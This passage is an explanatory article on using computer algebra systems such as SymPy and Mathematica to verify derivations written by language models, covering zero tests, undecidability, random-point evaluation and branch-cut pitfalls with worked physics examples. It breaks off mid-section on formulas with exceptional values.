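# Checking language-model derivations with computer algebra systems

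## What it means to check a derivation step with computer algebra

A computer algebra system is a program that manipulates mathematical expressions exactly, in symbolic form. Scientists and engineers use such systems to expand, factor, differentiate and integrate expressions and to solve equations. Examples include the commercial products Mathematica and Maple and the free systems SageMath and SymPy. More recently, researchers have also used them to check mathematics written by language models. A model can produce several pages of derivation with one wrong sign or factor of two, and the text reads just as smoothly after the mistake. A computer algebra system can recompute many of the steps, and its results don't depend on how well the text reads.

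SymPy, a Python library, stores every expression as a tree (Meurer, Smith and colleagues, *SymPy*, 2017). The expression $xy + 2$ has addition at the root, with the number 2 and the product $xy$ as its branches. The functions for differentiation, integration and simplification take one tree and return another according to programmed rules.

Numerical software works with decimal approximations, while SymPy works with exact expressions. Drexel University's *Sympy* illustrates this with $\sqrt 8$, for which Python's ordinary square-root function returns 2.8284271247461903 and SymPy returns $2\sqrt 2$. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, argue that errors can cascade through complicated mathematics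 for this reason. SymPy applies rules such as the product rule the same way however long the derivation is.

A proof assistant such as Lean is stricter than a computer algebra system. The user states the hypotheses and the theorem in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A computer algebra system returns an answer without a proof, but it can handle the loosely specified calculations of theoretical physics, a field that depends on models and justified approximations, as Lu and colleagues point out.

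### From a written step to a verdict

Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, slowed by a friction force $-bv$ proportional to its velocity $v$. Newton's second law gives $m\ddot x = -kx - b\dot x$, where the dots denote time derivatives. Dividing by $m$ and writing $\gamma = b/m$ and $\omega_0^2 = k/m$ turns this into

$$\ddot x + \gamma \dot x + \omega_0^2 x = 0.$$

The trial solution $x = e^{rt}$ works if $r$ solves the characteristic equation $r^2 + \gamma r + \omega_0^2 = 0$, whose roots are

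$$r = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \omega_0^2}.$$

With weak friction, the square root is imaginary, the mass oscillates, and its amplitude shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t/2}$. The decay rate is $\gamma/2$, or $b/2m$.

The force law, Newton's law and the definitions of $\gamma$ and $\omega_0$ are premises, which the derivation takes as given. A step is a move from one or more expressions to the next, such as from the characteristic equation to its roots. Suppose a model doesn't divide $\gamma^2$ by 4 in this step and writes $r = -\gamma/2 \pm \sqrt{\gamma^2 - \omega_0^2}$.

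To check a derivation step, a person or program first has to extract it from the surrounding prose and state an exact claim for the algebra system to test, usually that two expressions are equal. "Solve the quadratic" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false, but the claim that substituting the model's root $r$ into $r^2 + \gamma r + \omega_0^2$ gives zero can be tested. Another possible claim for the same step is that the model's root equals the one from the quadratic formula. If the claim is badly chosen, the test can miss the actual mistake.

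Next, the claim has to be translated into input that the system can run. SymPy follows Python's grammar, and SymPy's *Gotchas* describes the consequences. The written $3x$ must become `3*x`, and powers take `**` because `^` means "exclusive or" in Python. Python turns a bare `1/2` into the decimal 0.5 before SymPy receives it. Physics notation can also clash with SymPy's built-in names. SymPy uses `gamma` for the gamma function and `E` for the base of natural logarithms, so a careless translation of a damping constant or an energy puts a different object into the claim.

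The system also needs assumptions about the symbols. Without them SymPy treats each symbol as a general complex number and, according to SymPy's *Best Practices*, makes only those simplifications that hold for all complex values. It leaves $\sqrt{t^2}$ alone until the user declares $t$ positive, and then returns $t$. The oscillator runs into this as soon as someone writes the root in terms of the original constants. The equality

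$$\sqrt{\frac{b^2}{4m^2} - \frac{k}{m}} = \frac{\sqrt{b^2 - 4mk}}{2m}$$

holds for positive $m$, but for negative $m$ the right-hand side can have the opposite sign. No physicist bothers to write that a mass is positive, so the checker has to supply it.

The system can now run a zero test, a procedure that tries to decide whether the difference of two expressions is zero. SymPy's developers advise subtracting one side from the other, calling `simplify`, and checking whether the result is 0. Python's `==` is unsuitable because in SymPy it compares expression trees, so `(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1` gives `False`. The developers warn that the `simplify` test can fail and that no procedure can settle every case. Meurer and colleagues describe `simplify` as a set of routines and heuristics, so a result that doesn't look like zero may only mean that `simplify` could not reduce it further. A second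 function, `equals`, evaluates both sides numerically at random points.

The whole test for the oscillator takes a few lines of code. Text after `#` is a comment, and the numbers and formulas without an arrow are SymPy's output.

```python
>>> from sympy import symbols, sqrt, simplify
>>> g, w = symbols('gamma omega_0', positive=True)
>>> r = -g/2 + sqrt(g**2/4 - w**2)    # the correct root
>>> simplify(r**2 + g*r + w**2)
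0
>>> r = -g/2 + sqrt(g**2 - w**2)      # the slip
>>> simplify(r**2 + g*r + w**2)
3*gamma**2/4
```

The correct root leaves 0, so the claim holds. The incorrect root leaves $3\gamma^2/4$, which is positive for every positive $\gamma$, so the claim fails. This remainder is the difference between $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^2/4$, which is a clue to the cause of the error.

A third possible verdict is "inconclusive", which means that the system could neither confirm nor refute the claim, or ran out of time. SymPy's *Development Tips* notes that `equals(0)` returns `False` for an expression that cannot be zero and `None` when it cannot decide. Mathematica can return an equality test unevaluated, and Wolfram's documentation gives a case in which `PossibleZeroQ` then returns `True` with a warning that it could not rigorously establish the zero. The designer of the check has to decide how to treat an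 inconclusive verdict, since counting it as a pass lets errors through and counting it as a failure rejects correct work.

A definite verdict can also be wrong. The check may reject a correct step (a false rejection) or accept an incorrect one (a false acceptance). Using `==` as the zero test produces many false rejections. Rounding can produce a false acceptance, as in an example from Meurer and colleagues. If SymPy evaluates $\cos(e^{-100})$ to 25 digits and then subtracts 1, it returns exactly 0, which would confirm the false claim that the cosine equals 1. If it evaluates the whole difference at once, it raises its working precision as needed and returns about $-6.9 \times 10^{-88}$.

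### Correct algebra from a wrong equation

The slip in the square root is the easy case. Textbooks differ on how to define $\gamma$ for the damped oscillator. Some set $\gamma = b/m$, as above, and others set $\gamma = b/2m$, so that the equation of motion contains $2\gamma$. Either convention (a choice on which the formulas depend) gives the right physics if the author sticks to it. Suppose now that a model mixes them. It defines $\gamma = b/m$ and then writes

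$$\ddot x + 2\gamma \dot x + \omega_0^2 x = 0.$$

The algebra from here on is correct. The characteristic equation is $r^2 + 2\gamma r + \omega_0^2 = 0$, the roots are $r = -\gamma \pm \sqrt{\gamma^2 - \omega_0^2}$, and the amplitude shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$.

```python
>>> r = -g + sqrt(g**2 - w**2)
>>> simplify(r**2 + 2*g*r + w**2)
0
```

Every later step passes, and the decay rate comes out as $b/m$, twice the true value. For a mass of 1 kg, a spring constant of 1 N/m and $b = 0.2$ kg/s, the amplitude after ten seconds should be 37% of its initial value, but the derivation gives 14%. Some of the usual sanity checks also miss the error. The factor 2 has no units, so the dimensions still agree, and for $b = 0$ the formula correctly reduces to the frictionless oscillator. The predicted angular frequency is 0.980 radians per second and the true one is 0.995, so a quick look at the period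 would not reveal the error either.

This is a coherent error, a mistake that later steps follow consistently, so the derivation is self-consistent but wrong. SymPy correctly returned 0 in the last test because the root does solve the equation on the line above it. A step follows if the new expression is true given the earlier ones it came from. For the result to be right, the premises must also be right, and the derivation must carry them over correctly into its working equations. Passing the algebra checks shows only that the steps follow.

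Algebra can still catch this mistake if the claim is stated against the force law instead of the model's own equation. Newton's law with the stated force requires $mr^2 + br + k = 0$. Substituting the model's root, with $\gamma = b/m$, leaves $-br$ on the left-hand side, which is not zero. This test uses the same software and takes hardly more effort, but someone has to think of going back to the force law. If the model had misread the friction law, for example by missing that the problem specified a force proportional to $v^2$, this claim would pass as well.

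Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, report a checking run that contains both kinds of verdict. The problem came from cosmology and concerned the density of dark-matter halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies sit. The solution needed the integral of $X$ against a Gaussian distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, taken from a cutoff $\nu$ upwards. The correct value is

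$$\int_\nu^\infty X P(X)\,dX = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\nu^2/2\sigma^2},$$

and the solution had $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$. SymPy recomputed the integral and the check failed that step. The next step put the wrong integral into the formula for the mean halo density. There the checking script started from the solution's own flawed value, rebuilt the formula, and found a match, and the verdict was "Algebraically Consistent". Both verdicts are correct. The run ended in an overall score of 0 because the failure one step earlier was on record. In the oscillator with $2\gamma$ no such failure exists unless somebody tests the equation of motion against the force law.

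### Who states the claim

So a great deal depends on who picks the steps and states the claims, and researchers have arranged this in three ways.

A fixed program can do the whole check without a language model. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built one that scans a model's text while the model is still writing. It finds finished equations by pattern matching, splits a chain $a = b = c$ into the claims $a = b$ and $b = c$, and uses SymPy to compare the two sides of each claim numerically, at sampled values of any symbols they contain. Each check returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". "Holds" means that the two sides agreed numerically, which does not prove that they are equal. If a claim fails, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a short note that the line is incorrect, and lets the model continue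 from there.

Such a program is an independent check in the sense that its likely mistakes, such as misreading a formula, differ from those of the derivation. But its rules for identifying which equations are claims rely on form alone, so they can be wrong. Elimelech and colleagues discard equations with a bare symbol on one side, since these are usually definitions, and equations whose two sides contain different symbols, since these usually state a condition to solve. On the damped oscillator, those rules discard both $\gamma = b/m$ and the equation of motion, which has only a zero on its right-hand side, so SymPy never checks the two lines that contradict each other. The square-root error would also go undetected if the model wrote only "$r = \dots$". It would be caught if the model wrote the quadratic formula and then its faulty simplification in the same chain, because the program would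 compare those two expressions, which both contain $\gamma$ and $\omega_0$. The researchers state that valid calculations from a mistaken premise can go undetected, since the program tests each equation without reference to the problem or to earlier lines.

The second arrangement hands a finished derivation to a separate agent, a language model that can run programs. Gao and colleagues instruct theirs to divide the solution into numbered steps, identify the claims and formulas in each, and write and run a SymPy script for every calculation. If a script crashes, the agent has to rewrite it and run it again. It then compares the output with the solution and, after the last step, gives the whole solution a score of 0 or 1. The agent is also told to judge the logic and the concepts, so it could in principle notice that $\gamma = b/m$ and $2\gamma$ are inconsistent. The drawback is that a model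 now chooses the claims and writes the checking code, which expresses each claim in SymPy and interprets the result. In this study, the same model had produced the solutions, and it can make mistakes in the code as well.

In the third arrangement, the model doing the derivation calls the algebra system itself, partway through its work. Elimelech and colleagues observe that the model must then decide when to check. It also decides what to type. A model that has just written the equation of motion with $2\gamma$ may well copy that equation into SymPy's differential-equation solver. The solver will then return solutions that decay as $e^{-\gamma t}$, which agree with the derivation. If the model had typed $m\ddot x = -kx - b\dot x$ instead, the solver would have returned a decay rate of $b/2m$.

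## What theory says about deciding whether two expressions are equal

The check usually ends in a zero test, which determines whether the difference of two expressions is zero. How reliable the result is depends on what the expressions contain. A program can always decide whether two polynomials, or two fractions of polynomials, are equal, but no program can decide every case once the expressions can also include sines, exponentials and absolute values.

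### Canonical and normal forms

$(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are two representations of one polynomial. The textbook *Computer Algebra* calls a representation canonical if each object has only one form in it, so a program can test whether two objects are equal by checking whether their forms are identical. It calls a representation normal if zero has only one form, which is a weaker requirement but enough for a zero test.

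Expanding a polynomial in $x$ and collecting its terms gives a canonical form in which each power of $x$ appears at most once. Two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients in this form agree. With several variables, the system also needs a fixed order for the terms, or it would treat $x+y$ and $y+x$ as different.

A rational function is a fraction of two polynomials. Expanding the numerator and the denominator gives a normal form, because the fraction is zero only if its numerator is. This form isn't canonical, since equal rational functions such as $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$ and $x+1$ can still look different. Cancelling common factors and fixing the scale of the denominator makes it canonical. The computer algebra system REDUCE uses a quotient of two polynomials as its canonical form. According to its documentation, canonical forms are not known for some algebraic objects, such as surds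 (expressions with roots). *Normal Forms and Algebraic Representations* (Geddes, Czapor and Labahn, 1992) also presents normal forms for power series.

Polynomial algebra reaches further than it may seem. *Computer Algebra* gives the example

$$(\cos a - \sin b)(\cos a + \sin b) = \cos^2 a - \sin^2 b,$$

which is the same calculation as $(x-y)(x+y) = x^2-y^2$ with other names for $x$ and $y$. A program can therefore replace each function by a new symbol and expand. If the difference comes out as 0, the claim is proved, because a polynomial identity stays true whatever one substitutes for the symbols. If it doesn't, the claim may still be true, because the functions may be related. With $c$ for $\cos a$ and $s$ for $\sin a$, the polynomial $c^2+s^2-1$ isn't zero, but the expression it stands for is. Here the remedy is to tell the program that $s^2 = 1-c^2$. For the general case it would need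 to know every relation among the functions, however deeply someone nests them inside one another.

### Richardson's theorem

Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that this general problem has no algorithmic solution. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states the result for expressions built by addition, multiplication and composition from the rational numbers, $\pi$, $\ln 2$, a variable $x$, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every such expression $E$, whether $E = 0$ for all real $x$.

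Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a proof of a closely related result that shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that there is none. Given such an equation $p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0$, define a function of real variables

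$$L = -2 + 4p^2 + G\,(\sin^2 \pi x_1 + \dots + \sin^2 \pi x_n),$$

where $G$ is a polynomial with large positive values. The sines all vanish when every $x_i$ is an integer. If one of these integer points solves the equation, $L$ equals $-2$ there. If none does, $p^2$ is at least 1 at every integer point, so $L$ is at least 2, and a suitable choice of $G$ keeps $L$ above 1 everywhere in between. So $L$ is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has an integer solution.

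The claim $|L| = L$ holds everywhere exactly when $L$ is never negative, that is, when the equation has no integer solution. A program that could decide every claim of this form would solve Hilbert's tenth problem. Poonen gives automatic homework graders as an example of software that faces this question. The same construction works with a single variable if one replaces $x_1, x_2, \dots$ by functions such as $x\sin x$ and $x \sin x^3$, whose values, taken together as coordinates, come arbitrarily close to every point. Miklós Laczkovich later showed that $\pi$ isn't needed either. Whether a function is ever negative is undecidable even for functions built only from integers, $x$, addition, multiplication and the sine.

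The theorem is about the whole class of expressions. As Poonen points out, a single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable in this sense, because some algorithm answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which one. Most individual identities in a derivation are easy to prove.

Given enough time, a program can refute any false equality between expressions in Richardson's class. It can evaluate their difference at more and more rational values of $x$, with increasing precision, until it finds a point where the difference is clearly nonzero. If a program that never accepts a false equality could also confirm every true one, running it alongside this search would decide every case, which contradicts the theorem. Any such program must therefore leave some true equalities unconfirmed.

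This is why "`simplify` did not return zero" doesn't refute a claim. The true equalities that a system misses aren't always contrived ones, either. Maple 11 could not reduce to zero the difference between its symbol for a root of $z^4+bz^2+d$ and the explicit formula for that root,

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{-2b+2\sqrt{b^2-4d}}.$$

Such a verdict should count as inconclusive without further evidence. Numerical evaluation can supply that evidence if the two sides differ at some admissible point by more than any possible rounding error.

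Numerical evaluation is much less useful for proving that two expressions are equal. Suppose a claim contains no variables, such as $e^{e^r}+e^s+t=0$ for given rational numbers $r$, $s$ and $t$. Computing a thousand digits and finding only zeros doesn't prove that the sum is zero. According to Poonen, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all equations of this form, although one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open conjecture in number theory, is true.

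### Evaluation at random points

Even where a canonical form exists, it can take a lot of computation to find. The product $(a_1+b_1)(a_2+b_2)\cdots(a_{20}+b_{20})$ has 1,048,576 terms when expanded. According to the documentation for STACK, a system that marks students' mathematics automatically, comparing answers by expanding both sides is much too slow for assessment. Evaluating the same product at one point takes 20 additions and 19 multiplications.

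The Schwartz–Zippel lemma tells us how much such an evaluation is worth. Let $P$ be a polynomial of total degree $d$ that isn't zero, and choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of numbers. Then

$$\Pr[P = 0 \text{ at the chosen point}] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

For one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. For several variables, let $k$ be the highest power of $x_1$ in $P$. The coefficient of $x_1^k$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d-k$ in the remaining variables, so by induction it vanishes with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. If it doesn't vanish, $P$ becomes a polynomial of degree $k$ in $x_1$, which is zero with probability at most $k/|S|$. The two probabilities add up to at most $d/|S|$.

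If the difference between two expressions is a polynomial of degree 20 and sample values are drawn at random from a set of a million, a false claim of equality passes one trial with probability at most $20/10^6 = 2\times10^{-5}$. It passes three independent trials with probability at most $8\times10^{-15}$. A single nonzero value proves the claim false. All this assumes exact arithmetic, which takes little computation for integers of this size.

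The sample set has to be large compared with the degree. The polynomial $(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-20)$ is zero at every integer from 1 to 20, so a test that samples only those integers will never detect that it is nonzero. For two rational functions, the relevant degree is that of the numerator of their difference over a common denominator, and the samples have to avoid points where a denominator is zero.

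The bound doesn't carry over directly to logarithms, roots and special functions, because it relies on a nonzero polynomial having few zeros. The function $\sin \pi x$ is zero at every integer, so sampling only integers can't distinguish it from the zero function. Similarly, $|x|-x$ is zero for every positive $x$, so a checker that samples only positive numbers will accept $|x|=x$. That is correct if $x$ is a length, but not if $x$ is a coordinate that can be negative. Poonen constructs functions that are either zero everywhere or equal to 1 on some interval, and no algorithm can decide which. Sampling can miss the interval because its location isn't known in advance.

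Floating-point rounding also means that two equal expressions rarely give exactly equal numbers, so the checker has to accept any difference below some tolerance. The false claim $\tanh x = 1$ therefore passes if all the samples lie above 20, because the two sides then differ by less than $10^{-17}$ and ordinary floating-point arithmetic carries only about 16 digits. A sample between 0 and 1 refutes it.

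Rounding can also lead to false rejections. The identity

$$\frac{1-\cos x}{x^2} = \frac{2\sin^2(x/2)}{x^2}$$

holds for every nonzero $x$. At $x=10^{-8}$, however, ordinary arithmetic rounds the cosine to 1, so the left side comes out as 0 and the right side as 0.5. Repeating the evaluation with 40 digits removes the discrepancy. A checker that reports a failure should therefore first confirm it at higher precision, and also confirm that the sample lies in the range where the author meant the formula to hold. Samples outside that range can land beyond a branch cut, where the chosen value of a root or logarithm jumps.

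Elimelech and colleagues chose numerical comparison for their checker because symbolic simplification can be slow or fail. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time. When a claim fails, the program can report the two differing values and the substitution that produced them, which gives readers a counterexample they can recompute.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

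The checker can verify some steps without repeating the calculation. Finding an antiderivative can be hard, and sometimes no elementary one exists. Poonen mentions $e^{z^2}$, for which Joseph Liouville's nineteenth-century work rules one out. But checking a proposed antiderivative only requires differentiating it, which takes a few mechanical rules. Similarly, the checker can substitute a proposed solution into an equation or multiply out a proposed factorisation. It still needs a zero test afterwards, but often on simpler expressions than those in the original problem.

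Multiplying out can take too much memory, though. *Computer Algebra* reports that Abbott and colleagues factorised $x^{1155}-1$ with REDUCE in two megabytes of memory, then ran out of memory when they tried to multiply the factors back together. Random evaluation avoids this problem. If each trial picks its value at random from a million possibilities, a wrong factorisation of degree 1155 passes three trials with probability at most about $1.5\times10^{-9}$.

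Each of these checks may confirm only part of what was claimed in the step. For example, $(x^2-1)(x^2+1)$ multiplies out to $x^4-1$, but it isn't a complete factorisation, because $x^2-1$ factors further.

Differentiation can't detect a lost constant of integration. If a ball starts with velocity $v_0$ and has constant acceleration $a$, its velocity is $v_0+at$. A derivation that gives $v=at$ passes a check by differentiation, because both formulas have derivative $a$. Setting $t=0$ exposes the mistake, because the wrong formula gives $0$ instead of $v_0$.

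Definite integrals need more care. The derivative of $-1/x$ is $1/x^2$, and inserting the limits gives

$$\left[-\frac1x\right]_{-1}^{1} = -2$$

for the integral of a function that is positive everywhere. The integral actually diverges at $x=0$. The rule for inserting limits requires the antiderivative to be differentiable on the whole interval, and $-1/x$ isn't even defined at 0.

The integrand can also be perfectly smooth and the result still wrong. An average over an angle might lead to

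$$\int_0^{2\pi}\frac{dx}{2+\cos x} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt3} \approx 3.63.$$

One antiderivative is $\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\tan(x/2)}{\sqrt3}\right)$. Its derivative is correct on either side of $x=\pi$, but the function jumps at $x=\pi$. It is 0 at both limits of integration, so substituting them gives the wrong value 0 for the integral. Numerical integration to two digits is enough to catch the error. For integrals with infinite limits, even convergence is undecidable in general, as Paul Wang showed in 1974.

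Substitution has a similar gap. Substituting a candidate shows that it solves the equation, but no number of further substitutions or samples shows that the list of candidates is complete. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a preprint that classifies verification methods by what they can guarantee, calls this the completeness blind spot.

Consider a bead that slides without friction on a circular hoop of radius $R$, while the hoop spins about its vertical diameter with angular velocity $\omega$. If $\theta$ is the bead's angle from the bottom, it can stay at rest relative to the hoop when

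$$\sin\theta\,(R\omega^2\cos\theta - g) = 0.$$

A model that divides by $\sin\theta$ gets $\cos\theta = g/(R\omega^2)$, which passes when substituted back but omits the solutions $\theta=0$ and $\theta=\pi$. If the hoop spins slowly enough that $g/(R\omega^2)$ is greater than 1, the remaining formula has no real solution, even though the bead can rest at the bottom of the hoop.

Showing that a list of solutions is complete takes a separate argument. This is easy for a polynomial in one variable, because a polynomial of degree $n$ has exactly $n$ complex roots, counted with multiplicity. If the leading coefficient times the product of the factors $(x-r_i)$, taken over the listed roots $r_i$, expands to the original polynomial, no root is missing.

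Linear differential equations allow a similar count. The damped oscillator equation is of second order, so its general solution combines two independent solutions. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the roots of the characteristic equation, the proposed general solution is $Ae^{r_1t}+Be^{r_2t}$, and substitution confirms it for all values of $\gamma$ and $\omega_0$. To test independence, one computes the Wronskian, a determinant built from the two solutions and their derivatives:

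$$e^{r_1t}\cdot r_2e^{r_2t} - r_1e^{r_1t}\cdot e^{r_2t} = (r_2-r_1)\,e^{(r_1+r_2)t}.$$

This is nonzero unless $r_1=r_2$, which happens at $\gamma=2\omega_0$. In that case the two exponentials are the same function, and the formula lacks the solution $te^{-\gamma t/2}$. It still passes the substitution test, but it cannot match an arbitrary initial position and velocity.

### How SymPy and Mathematica combine the tests

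According to SymPy's documentation, "simplification" has no well-defined meaning, and the strategies behind `simplify` may change between versions. The function searches for a short result, by default one with few operations. For rational functions, `cancel` is the better choice because it always returns a quotient of expanded polynomials without common factors. If it returns a nonzero result for the difference of two expressions, they are not equal.

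SymPy's `equals` first applies `simplify` to the difference. If this leaves a remainder, `equals` calls `is_constant`, which evaluates the remainder at different points. If two values clearly differ, the remainder isn't constant and so can't be zero everywhere, and `equals` returns `False`. Matching values don't prove that the remainder is constant, so `is_constant` then tries differentiation. When a number remains, `equals` evaluates it and uses the result only if enough of its digits are reliable. Otherwise it may return `None`.

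In Mathematica, `Simplify` tries expanding, factoring and many other transformations and returns the simplest form it finds. `FullSimplify` tries a wider range, including transformations of special functions, and can take much longer. Neither is guaranteed to reduce every expression equal to zero to 0. `PossibleZeroQ` is a quick test that combines basic symbolic and numerical methods, and Wolfram's documentation describes it as not always accurate. It returns only `True` or `False`, so a script that reads only this value can't distinguish a proof from a numerical indication. For explicit algebraic numbers, such as $\sqrt2+\sqrt3$, the user can select a setting that uses exact methods with guaranteed results.

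Maple's `testeq` is more restrictive. It uses a probabilistic algorithm and returns `FAIL` for kinds of expression it can't handle, including some with square roots.

The table lists what a verdict establishes for each kind of expression and test, provided the software works correctly and the claim has the intended meaning.

| Expressions and test | "Holds" establishes | "Fails" establishes |
|---|---|---|
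| Polynomials, expanded with exact coefficients | The two sides are equal | The two sides are not equal |
| Polynomials of degree at most $d$, exact values at $n$ random points | A false claim would have passed with probability at most $(d/\lvert S\rvert)^n$ | The two sides are not equal |
| Rational functions, reduced to lowest terms | The two sides are equal wherever both are defined | The two sides are not equal |
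| Explicit algebraic numbers, exact methods | The two numbers are equal | The two numbers are not equal |
| Expressions with sines, exponentials, logarithms, absolute values, roots or special functions, `simplify` | The two sides are equal under the assumptions made about the symbols | Nothing yet, since a nonzero remainder is inconclusive |
| The same expressions, floating-point values at sample points | The two sides agree at those points within the tolerance | The two sides differ, if the gap exceeds the rounding error and the point lies in the intended range |

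## Branch cuts, domains and assumptions left unstated

Whether a computer algebra system accepts a step with roots or logarithms depends on the assumptions made about the symbols. For the damped oscillator, the checker had to add the assumption that the mass is positive. Assuming too little or too much can produce a wrong result.

### Principal values

The number 9 has two square roots, 3 and −3. Every nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms. If $e^w=z$, then $e^{w+2\pi i k}=z$ for every integer $k$, because $e^{2\pi i}=1$.

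A program that evaluates a formula needs a single value, so it uses the principal one. Write $z=|z|e^{i\theta}$ with $-\pi<\theta\le\pi$. The angle $\theta$ is the principal argument, $\operatorname{Arg} z$, and

$$\ln z = \ln|z| + i\operatorname{Arg} z, \qquad \sqrt z = e^{\frac12\ln z} = \sqrt{|z|}\,e^{i\theta/2}.$$

This logarithm is close to $i\pi$ just above −1 in the complex plane and close to $-i\pi$ just below it. The jump occurs along the whole negative real axis, which is the branch cut, and on the cut the function takes the value from above. The position of the cut is a convention, as Corless, Jeffrey and colleagues (2000) point out in *"According to Abramowitz and Stegun" or arccoth needn't be uncouth*. One of them, James Davenport, was taught a logarithm whose imaginary part runs from 0 to $2\pi$.

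Some familiar rules fail for principal values. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}=x$ gives the wrong sign at $x=-3$, since $\sqrt9=3$. For real $x$, $\sqrt{x^2}=|x|$. For complex $z$, Aslaksen (1996) shows in *Multiple-valued complex functions and computer algebra* that $\sqrt{z^2}$ equals $z$ in the right half-plane and $-z$ in the left.

The rule $\ln(zw)=\ln z+\ln w$ fails for principal values at $z=w=-1$, where the left side is $\ln 1=0$ and the right side is $i\pi+i\pi=2\pi i$. Complex analysis textbooks can still state the rule because they apply it to the set of all logarithms of each number. Aslaksen worked out corrected versions for principal values in *Can your computer do complex analysis?* and showed them to several people in complex analysis, but most were not very interested. He attributes this to the subject's traditional lack of emphasis on computation.

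The mathematician Thomas Clausen published a paradox in 1827 that shows how far a derivation can go wrong this way. For any integer $n$, $e^{1+2\pi i n}=e$. Raising $e^{1+2\pi in}$ to the power $1+2\pi i n$ therefore gives $e$ again. But the rule $(e^a)^b=e^{ab}$ gives

$$e^{(1+2\pi i n)^2}=e\cdot e^{-4\pi^2n^2},$$

and so $e^{-4\pi^2n^2}=1$. For $n=1$ the left side is about $7\times10^{-18}$. The mistake is in the power rule, which holds for real $a$ and $b$.

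### The unwinding number

Corless and Jeffrey (1996), in *The Unwinding Number*, repaired these rules with one extra function. Taking the logarithm of $e^z$ returns $z$ only up to a multiple of $2\pi i$, and the unwinding number $\mathcal K(z)$ is that multiple:

$$\mathcal K(z)=\frac{z-\ln e^z}{2\pi i}=\left\lceil\frac{\operatorname{Im}z-\pi}{2\pi}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next integer. It is 0 when $-\pi<\operatorname{Im}z\le\pi$ and increases by 1 with each further strip of height $2\pi$. This is the sign convention of the 2000 paper. The 1996 paper used the opposite sign, so anyone who combines formulas from the two will introduce an error.

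To correct the logarithm rule, write $zw=e^{\ln z+\ln w}$ and take logarithms:

$$\ln(zw)=\ln z+\ln w-2\pi i\,\mathcal K(\ln z+\ln w).$$

At $z=w=-1$ the sum of the logarithms is $2\pi i$, and its unwinding number is $\lceil 1/2\rceil=1$. The right side becomes $2\pi i-2\pi i=0$, which equals $\ln 1$. For square roots the same argument gives $\sqrt{zw}=\sqrt z\sqrt w\,(-1)^{\mathcal K(\ln z+\ln w)}$.

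Aslaksen derived from this exactly when each uncorrected rule is true, for nonzero $z$ and $w$:

| Rule | True exactly when |
|---|---|
| $\ln(zw)=\ln z+\ln w$ | $-\pi<\operatorname{Arg}z+\operatorname{Arg}w\le\pi$ |
| $\sqrt{zw}=\sqrt z\sqrt w$ | $-\pi<\operatorname{Arg}z+\operatorname{Arg}w\le\pi$ |
| $\ln z^2=2\ln z$ | $-\pi/2<\operatorname{Arg}z\le\pi/2$ |
| $\sqrt{z^2}=z$ | $-\pi/2<\operatorname{Arg}z\le\pi/2$ |
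| $\sqrt{1/z}=1/\sqrt z$ | $z$ is not a negative real number |
| $\ln e^z=z$ | $-\pi<\operatorname{Im}z\le\pi$ |

The first two rules hold whenever one of the factors is positive. Aslaksen also adapted eight tests from David Stoutemyer's 1991 article on errors in computer algebra. In one, a system should simplify $\sqrt{z^2}$ to $z$ if the user has declared $z$ positive, but at most to $|z|$ if $z$ is only known to be real.

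### Errors in both directions

When $n$ moles of an ideal gas expand at constant temperature from volume $V_1$ to $V_2$, the entropy changes by

$$nR\ln\frac{V_2}{V_1}=nR(\ln V_2-\ln V_1).$$

Rewriting $\ln(V_2/V_1)$ as $\ln V_2 - \ln V_1$ is correct for volumes, which are positive, but SymPy will not reduce the difference between the two expressions to zero unless the user declares the symbols positive. A numerical test can do worse and reject this correct step if it samples a negative volume. At $V_1=-1$ and $V_2=1$, the first expression is $i\pi$ and the second is $-i\pi$, and higher precision doesn't remove the gap.

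An easy way to prevent such rejections is to declare every symbol positive, but this fails for coordinates that can be negative. The electric field at position $x$ on the axis of a ring with charge $Q$ and radius $R$ is

$$E=\frac{kQx}{(x^2+R^2)^{3/2}},$$

where $k$ is Coulomb's constant. Far from the ring one can neglect $R^2$, and a model might then simplify $kQx/(x^2)^{3/2}$ to $kQ/x^2$. On the positive side of the ring this is right. On the negative side, the field of a positive charge points in the negative direction, and the simplified formula has it pointing back towards the ring.

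```python
>>> from sympy import symbols, Rational
>>> x = symbols('x', positive=True)
>>> x/(x**2)**Rational(3, 2) - 1/x**2
0
>>> x = symbols('x', real=True)
>>> (x/(x**2)**Rational(3, 2) - 1/x**2).subs(x, -1)
-2
```

With $x$ declared positive, SymPy accepts the wrong step, and so does a numerical test that samples only positive values.

### Formulas with exceptional values

Some formulas are true for almost all parameter values and false for a few. This is generic validity. Corless and Jeffrey call the resulting errors the specialization problem. The standard example is

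$$\int x^n\,dx=\frac{x^{n+1}}{n+1},$$

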